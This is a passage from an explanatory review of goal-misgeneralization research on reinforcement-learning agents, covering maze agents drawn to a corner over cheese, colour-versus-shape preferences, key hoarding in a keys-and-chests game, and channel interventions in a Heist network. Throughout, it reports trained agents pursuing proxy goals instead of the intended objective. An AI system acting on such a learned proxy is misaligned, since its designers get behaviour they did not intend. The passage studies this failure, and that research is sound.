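Results for the other agents were similarly mixed. The team repeated the regression for thirteen of them, with training regions of size 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each agent. In all thirteen, cheese was less attractive when it was further from the corner or more steps away. Greater straight-line distance from the decision square made cheese less attractive in nine agents, though often only slightly. The estimated effect of that distance was zero in three agents, and in one it made cheese more attractive.

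The evidence for an effect of walking distance also has a possible flaw. The regression predicts whether the agent eventually reaches the cheese, and a longer route gives the agent more opportunities to take a wrong turn by chance. The agent could be equally likely to set out for near and distant cheese and still reach the distant cheese less often. The hand-edited mazes avoid this problem because the team measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese. Lengthening the walk while keeping the straight-line distances the same reliably lowered that probability. Edits that changed the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make, and their results were suggestive but mixed.

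The agent very probably responds to how far it has to walk to the cheese and to how far the cheese is from its old location. A separate response to visual nearness is plausible but not established. An experimenter could test for it by building pairs of mazes that differ in straight-line distance and little else, then comparing the agent's first moves.

### Cheese that the network detects and the mouse passes by

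The agent seems to detect cheese in unusual places even when it skips it. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, out of 128 at a point about halfway through the network, whose activity tracks the cheese. When they moved the cheese around a maze, the spot of high activity moved with it, including to places far from the training region.

The activity in these channels also affects where the mouse goes. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced this activity with activity copied from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

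Like real cheese, the copied activity did not always attract the mouse. In the team's examples, the mouse went to the corresponding spot when the activity came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, but ignored the activity and carried on towards the top right when it came from a maze with cheese far from that corner.

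## Do agents follow an object's colour or its shape?

In a second Maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and let the program put it anywhere in the maze. This ruled out location as a proxy, so the agent had to find its target by appearance. Every training target was both yellow and a line, so training gave the agent no reason to favour either colour or shape.

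The researchers then offered the trained agent a yellow gem and a red line, placed at random. It took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This excludes cases in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. In the earlier version of the study, Koch and colleagues instead describe an agent trained on a yellow gem that had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, except that it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

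They call this kind of failure "observation ambiguity", because several features in the image identify the goal and the test separates them. We can't tell from the reward which feature is the right one. An agent that takes the yellow gem is pursuing the wrong goal only if its designers wanted it to collect lines.

### Objects that vanish from the agent's image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated this experiment, and their agents also reliably went for the yellow gem across training runs with different random seeds. But they found that the two objects were not equally easy to see in the shrunken images that the agents receive.

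The maze is 25 squares across and the image is 64 pixels wide, so each square is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the picture erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. Objects that survived were one to four coloured pixels in size. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

A rough calculation of how much the vanishing objects could matter assumes that they vanish independently of each other. It also assumes that if an agent can see only one object, it goes to that one, and if it can see neither, it picks one at random. Both objects are visible in 40% of levels, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference would then reach the gem first 65% of the time, and an agent that always chose the gem when it could see it would do so 85%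 of the time. The original 89% is close to 85%, so the agent probably did have a strong preference for the gem. However, an object of one to four pixels has hardly any shape, so the experiment tested colour against a shape that the agent could barely detect.

The line presumably vanished just as often during training, so the agent may also have learned a way to search for a target it couldn't see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest this could be a rule such as following the left-hand wall. In later tests with invisible objects, some of their agents reached the object in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

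### A hundred agents in a cleaner maze

To make the comparison fairer, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game. Every maze is 5×5 squares and fills the image, so each square is about 13 pixels wide. The lines and gems have pure colours. The mazes have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. Touching either object ends the level. Training an agent takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original game. The researchers trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million levels.

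The first experiment used 100 agents that had learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds, each trained with a different random seed. Every agent was tested on the same 1,000 levels. Trained agents reach an object in about 4 steps, so a much longer average would show that an agent had lost its skills. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, most agents kept their skills and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. This looks like the original result.

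When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. An agent that followed only the colour yellow should go to a green line no more often than to a red one.

### Yellow in three channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that depends on how a computer stores colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called the red, green and blue channels. Each grid has one number per pixel, from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). A pure yellow pixel has 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue channel.

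| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

The background is black, which is 0 in every channel, so the yellow line appears as an identical bright line in the red and green channels. An agent can find the line using either channel and gets the same training reward both ways.

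The test result depends heavily on which colour channel the agent relies on. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it sees only the yellow gem. A green line, however, looks exactly like the training target in that channel. This agent should therefore prefer the gem to a red line, but a green line to the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel should do the opposite. An experimenter who tested only the green-channel agent would conclude that it follows colour if they used only a red line, and shape if they used only a green one.

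Shape still plays a part in this explanation. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to brightness in that channel would not prefer the line. An agent that does prefer it is probably responding to shape within the channel.

The backgrounds may explain why the red line produced less variety than the green one. The game's textures contain more of some colours than others, so an object can stand out better in one channel than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between the two lines, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

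If the explanation is correct, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The researchers tested this with a regression across the 100 agents and got an R² of 0.56, meaning that the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The relationship was strong, but weaker than they had expected. One agent, named Agent-8894 after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It seems to have preferred green to red but cared more about the line shape than about colour. The paper's abstract attributes the preference for colour to the choice of channel. Its conclusion is more cautious and better supported by the regression, attributing only part of the preference to the way images encode colour.

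In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the target is visible only in the red channel. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel. They expected the agents to go for the line, since the choice of channel could no longer mislead them. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers do not explain why.

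Some of these agents may have avoided the yellow line because it contains as much green as a green line does. In other tests, agents trained on the red line chose it over a green or blue line more than 80% of the time, which is more than a full preference alone should produce. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may treat green and blue lines as walls.

### The same training, different preferences

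The agents that preferred the green line and those that preferred the yellow gem were trained the same way and differed only in their random seed. Here the seed also determines which levels an agent trains on, so the results don't show whether the levels or the starting weights matter more. Either way, the designers would have had no warning, because agents with opposite preferences can be equally good at reaching the yellow line.

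The seed appears to matter more in some tests than in others. With textured backgrounds and a red line, most agents made the same choice, so retraining the agent a few times would have suggested a stable preference for colour. Tests with a green line revealed existing differences between the agents.

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has 255 in all three channels, so there are even more ways to detect the target. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for unusual behaviour. Some of the agents they found were one of a kind:

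- **Agent-439** was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its skills.
- **Agent-2875** did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but was strongly drawn to purple lines.
- **Agent-2505** had no colour preference and performed well in every test.

Two other agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as though they ignored the blue channel.

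These preferences are too strong to be sampling errors, since with 1,000 levels the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. But the researchers searched 22 measurements per agent for anything odd, and such a search will always find some extremes. The figure of one in 512 is the frequency of one particular oddity. The researchers list ten of the 512 agents as outliers of some kind, and a different set of tests would probably have produced a different list.

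Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn anything general about objects. They still expect agents with more complex vision to show real preferences between colour and shape.

### Twelve targets and 276 choices

In 2026, Brown and Young found instead that their agents followed shape more than colour on average. Their mazes were 8×8 grids in 128×128-pixel images, so each square was 16 pixels wide. The 12 training targets combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each target for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, with each copy assigned one of the eight red or black targets. This produced 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original 12.

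Each agent then faced the 276 pairs of objects described earlier, which included a colour and two shapes that had never belonged to a target. The agents had trained with only one object in the maze at a time, so their choices between two could have been erratic.

To see whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo method that ranks chess players. If the objects' scores are s₁ and s₂, the agent should choose the first with probability

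1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the remaining quarter. They predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73% of these pairs, leaving out near-ties. So 24 scores can stand in for an agent's 276 separate preferences fairly well. (Among their 512 agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek list just one with circular preferences, for cyan over yellow, yellow over purple and purple over cyan. The margins were so small that they put it down to chance.)

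This figure of nearly 90% comes from predicting an agent's choices from its other choices. Predicting them from the agent's training is harder.

Brown and Young measured the effect of each colour and shape by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. The maze walls were also black, which may have made black targets hard to find by colour, and agents with black targets relied on shape. Black therefore accounts for part of shape's average lead over colour.

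Agents sometimes followed colour instead of shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds. Which one they follow seems to depend on the particular colour and shape.

However, each of these results comes from a single agent with one random seed. The seed changed preferences considerably in the earlier experiments, so another red-diamond agent might have different preferences. Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of targets serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for broad averages, such as shape against colour, but less so for an individual feature. For example, the average for crosses among the single-stage agents without distractors comes from only three agents.

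### What the first target leaves behind

Brown and Young found that agents trained on one target and then another kept preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross was still strongly attracted to blue objects and to diamonds, as well as to crosses. Across all the two-stage agents, features that belonged only to the first target scored much higher than they did in otherwise similar agents whose first target lacked them.

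This makes sense because an agent learning to reach a red cross in the second stage never meets a blue diamond, so an attraction to blue diamonds doesn't reduce its reward and training doesn't directly discourage it. The experiment doesn't show how long such preferences would last if the agent had to pass up its old target to reach the new one.

Quirks of individual seeds probably don't explain the result either. The 96 two-stage agents come from only 12 first-stage networks, so a quirk in one network could appear in all eight of its copies. But persistence showed up as a large average difference across many features, and unrelated quirks are unlikely to favour the first target so consistently.

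When the two targets shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more attracted to red, but it was much less attracted to crosses than an agent that trained only on a red cross. The first agent was probably already going to the red cross because of its colour, so it had little to learn about the shape. The training curves support this. Performance often dropped when the target changed and then quickly recovered, but some agents had no drop because the new target had a feature they already pursued.

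As a result, the order of training mattered when the targets shared a feature. Agents were often much less attracted to a cross when it was in the second target they trained on than when it was in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the targets shared no features.

### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its list of targets. Their model replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. It simulates how these numbers would change during training if they moved in the direction that raised the chance of reaching the target. Brown and Young call the method latent policy gradients. The numbers are "latent" because they are not measured directly, and a policy gradient is the direction of change that raises a policy's expected reward.

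In the model, φ describes an object with a list of ten 0s and 1s, in which the 1s mark its colour and its shape. The latent numbers form a second list, w, and a table of weights called the saliency matrix, S, determines how strongly each affects behaviour. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

and if it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).

Simulated training raises the target's value, and a setting called τ makes the rise stop at 1/τ, so that the agent never becomes perfectly reliable. Every update changes w in the direction Sᵀφ, so more salient features gain value faster. If all the latent numbers start at zero and the agent trains on a single target φ, the value of any other object φ′ at the end is

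v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The fraction measures how similar the object is to the target. It equals 1 for the target and 0 for an object that has nothing in common with it. Brown and Young therefore read SSᵀ as a table of how similarly the network treats different features.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every shape has a salience of 2 and every colour a salience of 1, that features don't affect one another, and that all values start at zero. The target is a red cross, and its similarity to itself is 2² + 1² = 5. A blue cross shares only the shape, which contributes 2² = 4, so it gets 4/5 of the target's value. A red ring shares only the colour, which contributes 1² = 1, so it gets 1/5. Salience is squared because it affects both how fast the agent learns about a feature and how strongly the feature then affects its choices, so a salience ratio of 2 to 1 becomes a value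 ratio of 4 to 1.

Brown and Young fitted the model to their data and estimated τ at 0.698. This gives the target a value of about 1.43, so the agent reaches it about 81% of the time. With the invented saliences, the blue cross would have a value of 1.15 and the red ring 0.29. If the agent reached one of the two, it would be the blue cross about 70% of the time.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross, and that a target's full value is 1. After the first stage, red is worth 0.2 and the diamond shape 0.8. The red cross therefore starts the second stage at 0.2 and needs 0.8 more. Red gets a fifth of that increase and the cross shape gets the rest.

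| Training | Value of red | Value of the cross shape | Value of the diamond shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The second agent values red more than the first does and values crosses less, and it still values diamonds, as in the experiments. Diamonds keep their value because the model has no cross-effects between features, so nothing in the second stage can lower it.

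In the fitted model, training on one feature can change how attractive another is. For example, training on a diamond makes circles more attractive, while training on a cross makes rings less so. The diagonal entries of the fitted similarity table measure the strength of each feature. They are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for plus signs and for rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red falls between crosses and diamonds, which fits the behaviour of the red-cross and red-diamond agents. This match isn't independent evidence, because the researchers fitted the table to data that included those agents.

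To test the model more widely, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with a distractor, an object that has no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298 agents. With 57 fitted settings shared by all agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, excluding near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when the researchers removed runs in which an agent reached neither object, so part of the higher figure comes from predicting whether agents will reach either object.

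The full model was right in 87.71% of pairs. A version that used only the last target was right in 77.28%, so the earlier stage matters. A version given both targets but not their order reached 87.10%; the effects of order are real but account for little of the variation.

These accuracies are for the agents the researchers used to fit the model, but the model also did well on agents it had not been fitted to. The researchers measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. When they fitted the model only to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents, its error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely.

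In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), a reader asked whether an agent would follow shape if its training included other objects of the same colour but different shapes. The model suggests that the agent would rely more on shape. Suppose the target is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond. In the model, each update raises the value of the target's features in proportion to the chance of missing the target, and lowers the value of the distractor's features in proportion to the chance of reaching the distractor. Red belongs to both objects, so the two effects partly cancel out, while the cross shape gets the full increase. The model predicted agents with distractors well even when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents without them, which supports the equations in general but not this particular prediction.

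### Why the studies disagree

Agents followed colour over shape in the original experiment, the choice of channel explained much of their behaviour in the second study, and they followed shape on average in the third. Object size may explain much of this difference. A maze square is two or three pixels wide in the original experiment, about 13 in the simplified maze and 16 in Brown and Young's mazes. Shape had more influence where the agent had enough pixels to detect it. But the studies also differ in their networks, colours, backgrounds and length of training, so this comparison can't establish that size is the cause.

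The colours matter because yellow combines the red and green channels. A red line shares one of those channels with the yellow line, so the original test didn't compare the right colour with an entirely wrong one. Brown and Young used pure red, green and blue, which each have their own channel, along with black.

Brown and Young's agents could still be relying on single colour channels. The black walls and black objects suggest that the floor is a light colour. If it is white, with 255 in every channel, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, so an agent that relied on that channel could not tell them apart. It would seem to follow shape and ignore colour, for much the same reason that agents in the simplified maze seemed to follow colour. Brown and Young did not test for this, but could do so by changing one channel at a time.

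They describe the stronger effect of shape as consistent with earlier work on convolutional networks, including *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). That study tested whether a network trained to classify photographs matched an object to another of the same shape or to one of the same colour. The network matched by shape 68% of the time in one set of images and 97% in another. But it had learned from ordinary photographs, in which shape may be a better guide than colour to what an object is.

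Image classifiers tend to favour colour when colour and shape predict the label equally well, which is closer to the situation of the maze agents. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two kinds of convolutional network on images of this sort. Afterwards, an object's colour was much easier to read from the network's internal activity than its shape. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* reports that colour was by far the preferred cue for simple shapes in three different kinds of network. A general preference for shape in convolutional networks therefore can't explain what Brown and Young found. (Why one feature wins over another is a wider question.)

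The classifier studies also differ on how much the random seed matters. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, the order of preference hardly changed across ten sets of starting weights. Ritter and colleagues found that networks differing only in their seed varied greatly in how strongly they preferred shape, although they were almost equally accurate. The most useful next experiment on the maze agents would be to train them on the same yellow line at several image sizes, with many seeds at each size. If the choice depends on object size, more agents should choose the line over the gem as the image gets larger, whichever channel they rely on.

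## Why do agents collect keys they cannot use?

In the colour and shape tests, the agent had to reach only one object, and touching it ended the level. In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agent needed a key to open a chest, and only opening the chest earned a reward. The experiment tested how an agent trained on this game behaved when there were more keys than it could use.

### A game with too few keys

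Langosco and colleagues took the game from Matthew Barnett's 2019 proposal. In Barnett's version, an agent moves around a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it steps on and can carry any number of them. When it steps on a chest while holding any key, the chest opens, the agent gets a reward, and both the key and the chest disappear. Without a key, the agent walks over the chest without opening it.

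Barnett wanted chests to be plentiful in training and keys to be scarce. He hoped the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. He would then test it in much larger mazes with many keys and few chests. If the agent found its way around and gathered many keys but opened few chests, it would have kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal.

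Any competent player of this game picks up keys, so Barnett also asked for a comparison with two hand-written programs to see which the trained agent resembled more. One would collect keys as efficiently as possible, and the other would open as many chests as possible.

One reader doubted that the experiment would work if the agent could see the whole maze. Such an agent could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, a rule that works just as well when keys are plentiful. The reader expected an agent that saw only the 5×5 area around it to hoard keys, picking up every one it saw and spending little time looking for chests.

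### What the trained agent did

Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and their test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them and every image showed it the whole maze. They report that this behaviour was consistent across random seeds, but they do not give a count of the spare keys.

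"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" classes collecting keys as an instrumental goal, one that is useful only as a means to the intended objective. Unlike the proxies in CoinRun and Maze, collecting keys did not match the reward perfectly in training, because picking up a key and opening a chest are separate events and a level can end with a key unused.

In training, the agent never had a reason to leave a key behind. The levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and playing well meant picking up every key the agent could reach in time. The goals of collecting every key and collecting every usable key therefore led to the same behavior.

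The learning algorithm can teach an agent to seek keys almost as if they were rewarded, even though they give no reward. In training, a chest usually opens soon after the agent picks up a key. Once the critic has learned this, its estimate of future reward rises when the agent gets a key, and the algorithm reinforces the action that led to the key. With a discount factor of 0.999, a key picked up 10 steps before the chest opens is worth 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, of the chest's reward.

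This account is an inference from how actor-critic training works, since Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun. They themselves suggest that collecting keys is a "less sparse" objective than opening chests. Keys were rarer than chests in training, but the agent could pick one up at any time, whereas it could open a chest only if it already had a key. It therefore picked up keys earlier than it opened chests, and at least as often.

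### How much reward does hoarding lose?

The agent's average return was much lower in the test levels than in training. The two kinds of level may not have offered the same reward, so this gap doesn't measure how much return the agent lost by hoarding keys. The most chests an agent can open in a level is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. The levels in this table are invented, but they have the proportions that Langosco and colleagues used.

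| Level | Keys | Chests | Most chests the agent can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Test, with the numbers swapped | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Test, with the same number of keys | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A perfect player would earn half as much as in training if the test levels were like the last row. If they were like the second row, it would open as many chests as before, though it might have to walk further between them. Langosco and colleagues describe the levels by their ratios of keys to chests, so we cannot tell from the size of the fall in reward how much of it the agent caused.

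They do point out that gathering the spare keys brings no extra reward and lowers the discounted return. The loss from delay alone is small, however. As an illustration, suppose that a level has two chests worth 1 each. An agent that goes straight for them opens them at steps 20 and 40, and one that gathers spare keys first opens them at steps 60 and 80. With a discount factor of 0.999, their returns are

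0.999²⁰ + 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 1.941

0.999⁶⁰ + 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 1.865

The detour reduces the return by about 4% with a discount factor of 0.999, and would reduce it by about 33% with a factor of 0.99. If the level ran out of time before the second agent reached its second chest, that agent would lose about half of the return, even at 0.999.

Procgen scores are usually undiscounted sums of reward. If the plotted scores were calculated this way, delay did not affect them, and the fall must have come from chests that weren't there or that the agent never opened.

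This affects whether hoarding counts as goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to earn little reward in the new setting. An agent that collects every spare key and then opens every chest in time has hardly failed at the intended objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for such cases in one version of their definition, where they call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return on the intended objective. If we scale the best return in the illustration to 1, the detour lowers the return by 0.04, so the level would be C-distinguishing if C were 0.03 but not if it were 0.05.

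Because delay reduces the agent's reward only slightly, a few training levels with spare keys might not discourage hoarding much. The agent would lose substantial reward only in levels where collecting spare keys left it too little time to open the chests.

### Are keys the goal, or only the first stage?

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A reader of the earlier version of the study suggested that the objective was instead to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Both descriptions predict that the agent will gather spare keys, but they differ on what it does once no keys are left in the maze.

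The paper's wording slightly favours the reader's suggestion. It describes the agent as leaving the last chest until it has all the keys, and as only occasionally failing to open the remaining chests, which suggests that it usually gets to them in the end. But the agent also opens some chests before it has collected all the keys, so the two stages aren't strictly separate. It could do this without any interest in chests, since an agent carrying a key automatically opens any chest it walks over.

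A third possibility is that the agent has kept a habit that was efficient when keys were scarce. In training, each key was worth one chest, and an efficient player would take keys and chests in whatever order was convenient. If the agent still treats every key as worth a chest, it will pick up spare keys whenever they are near. This partly explains where the behaviour came from, so it could be true alongside either of the other explanations. But it makes a different prediction when a chest is close and the spare key is far away.

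Two test levels could separate these descriptions. In both, the agent already holds a key and there is one chest left.

| Description | Chest nearby, spare key far away | Chest far away, no keys in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Collects keys for their own sake | Goes to the key | Has no reason to go to the chest |
| Collects all keys, then opens all chests | Goes to the key | Goes to the chest |
| Treats every key as worth a chest | Goes to the chest | Goes to the chest |

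The report that the agent "goes out of its way" for keys counts against the third description, at least if the agent passed nearby chests to reach the keys. Measuring how far the agent will detour for a spare key would settle this better than watching videos.

The rules for ending a level could complicate the first test. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, the level ends when the agent has opened as many chests as it can. If the original game has a similar rule, opening the last chest would stop the agent from collecting more keys, so an agent that collected keys for their own sake would do best to collect the remaining keys first. But in training there were always more chests than keys, so the agent could not have learned to save the last chest.

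The agent may also be unable to tell that a key is spare, which requires comparing the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so the comparison always had the same answer and learning it would not have improved the agent's performance. Hoarding would then come from missing knowledge about the new levels, and would be weaker evidence of what the agent pursues. A level with several keys and no chests would help test this explanation, because the agent could recognize that the keys were useless without counting.

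### The comparison Barnett asked for

No published study appears to have compared a trained agent with both of Barnett's programs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closest. Their mazes are 13×13 squares and contain either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind, so a drop in its score can't be due to a lower limit on the number of openings. (Random walls sometimes make a key or chest unreachable.)

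For each level, they computed the return of an ideal chest-opener by searching through the possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Each order interleaves three keys and three chests so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. With 10 keys and 3 chests, there are 720 ways to choose and order the keys, 6 ways to order the chests and 5 ways to interleave them, which gives 21,600 orders. The program finds the shortest walks between the objects and keeps the order with the highest discounted return.

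This gives the score of one of Barnett's two programs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the score to find levels where an agent in training was doing much worse than it could, but they did not compare the agent's route with the ideal one. For the other program, they defined a proxy reward that counts keys as well as chests. Agents trained on few or no 10-key levels scored poorly on chests but well on the proxy, as they would if they were hoarding keys.

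One way to measure how closely an agent resembles either program would be to count the keys it picks up when it already holds enough for all the remaining chests. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, an ideal key-collector would pick up 7 more keys than it could use, while an ideal chest-opener would pick up a spare key only if it lay on the way. This count would be a better measure than the score alone, because a hoarder and an efficient player can have nearly the same return, as the illustration with two chests shows. It would also be more reliable than checking whether the agent collects keys early, because a short detour for a second key can be worthwhile if it saves a longer walk later.

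### The keys in the corner of the screen

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent in the original experiment sometimes spent the rest of the level trying to collect the icons in the top right corner that show the keys it is holding, instead of going on to the remaining chests. The agent can't reach these icons.

The agent has no memory, so the icons are its only way to tell whether it is holding a key. The network therefore has to respond to them somehow. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so the filters that detect a key in a corridor could also respond to a key icon in the corner.

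The test levels would make this confusion worse. In training, chests were plentiful and the agent soon used any key it picked up, so icons didn't stay on the screen for long. In the test, half the keys had no chest to open, and their icons stayed until the end of the level. Once the agent had collected every key in the maze, the icons were the only things left that looked like keys.

If this explanation is right, the icons don't help much to distinguish the first two descriptions. An agent that collects keys for their own sake would go to the icons, but so would one that collects all the keys before turning to the chests, because it would never seem to have finished collecting. The behaviour does suggest that the agent responds to the appearance of a key, whether or not reaching it would help open anything.

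The agent might instead be drawn to the top right corner itself, like the agent trained with the cheese fixed there. That seems unlikely, because the keys-and-chests rules don't tie the reward to that corner. Moving the icons to another corner would test this, and replacing them with a plain number would show whether their appearance matters.

The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues already removes most of the visual confusion. Their agent receives a set of grids instead of a picture, with the keys in the maze on one grid and the keys in the inventory on another. Their agents still scored well on the proxy reward while neglecting chests, so mistaking inventory icons for keys probably doesn't cause hoarding in general.

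### Heist without its locks

Levels in the original Heist game have up to three locks. The agent has to collect the blue key, then the green one and then the red one before it can reach the gem, which is the only source of reward. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town examined what an agent trained on this game does when the locks are gone.

The student trained a small network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of the usual 15, for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. The agent reached an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put the three keys and the gem in separate arms. The agent could go straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first about 93% of the time, compared with about 25% if it had chosen an arm at random.

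The agent can go to a gem when there are no keys, since some ordinary Heist levels contain only a gem. But in training, a blue key in the maze always came with a blue lock, so taking the key was always right and the agent never had to check whether a lock was in its way.

This result fits a learned sequence better than a general attraction to keys. An agent that collected as many keys as possible would have no reason to prefer blue to green or red. We can't assume that the keys-and-chests agent also learned a sequence, because its keys were interchangeable and its training rewarded no particular order. In both games, though, the agent keeps performing a step that was necessary in training after it has lost its purpose.

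### How the network marks its next target

The student also looked for the part of the network that determines which object the agent goes to. In the maze agent, Mini and colleagues had found eleven channels that followed the position of the cheese. To test whether a Heist network has separate channels for each key and for the gem, the student sent the agent along the same path four times with a different object at the end. Mostly the same channels were active each time, but their average activity depended on the object.

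These values also changed during an ordinary game. At the start, some channels had strongly negative values in the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around it rose to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 by the end of the level. The thesis calls this spatial gating, because the negative values mark out regions of the maze.

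To test whether the marks affect behaviour, the student set the activity to zero in three of the four arms of the cross-shaped maze. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time, although the maze had not changed. It avoided the other three arms even when the objects in them were swapped. Erasing the marks in 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

The overall level of activity matters too. When the student added the same number to every value in the fourth convolutional layer, the agent often changed its target:

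| Number added to every value | Most common first target | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| −5.8 | Red key | 52% |

The student's explanation is that the values are less negative later in the game, so raising them puts the network in the state it is normally in after the agent collects the blue key, and the network then sends the agent to the green key. This doesn't explain why lowering the values favours the red key, and the student is unsure why it does.

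This account would explain the agent's behaviour in the maze without locks. All three keys are still in the maze, as they are at the start of a full level, so the network is probably in the state that goes with the blue key. The missing locks do not seem to change that state enough to send the agent to the gem. Adding a number in the first convolutional layer could send the agent to the gem in 50% of runs, compared with at most 3% in the fourth layer. The student suggests that changes made early in the network can bypass the learned order.

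The account is less clear about how the agent chooses between several marked regions. At the start of a level, the agent has not yet reached any of the three keys, and negative values at all three locations would not be enough to single out the blue one. Activity levels differ between objects, which may determine the order, but the experiment that erased whole arms shows only that the agent needs a mark to enter an arm.

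The evidence also comes from one small network in one game. Most results are for a single saved version from its training. The general pattern appeared in other versions, but the roles of individual channels changed. Adding a large number to every value can put the network in a state that never occurs in play, so the agent may change direction for reasons unrelated to how it normally chooses. Setting values to zero is a gentler test, because zero is within their normal range.

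## What decides which feature becomes the proxy?

A CoinRun agent could have learned to go to the coin, and a maze agent to go to the cheese. Both goals would have earned full reward in training, but the agents learned proxies instead. Langosco and colleagues left open which proxies agents are most likely to learn. They suggested that a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended objective, either because it uses features that are simpler for the network or because the agent encounters it more often than the reward. Another explanation is that training rarely contradicts the proxy.

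### Simplicity, frequency and missing counterexamples

The simplicity explanation fits CoinRun best, because an agent can move right when it is safe without locating a target, but to go to the coin it has to find a few yellow pixels in every image.

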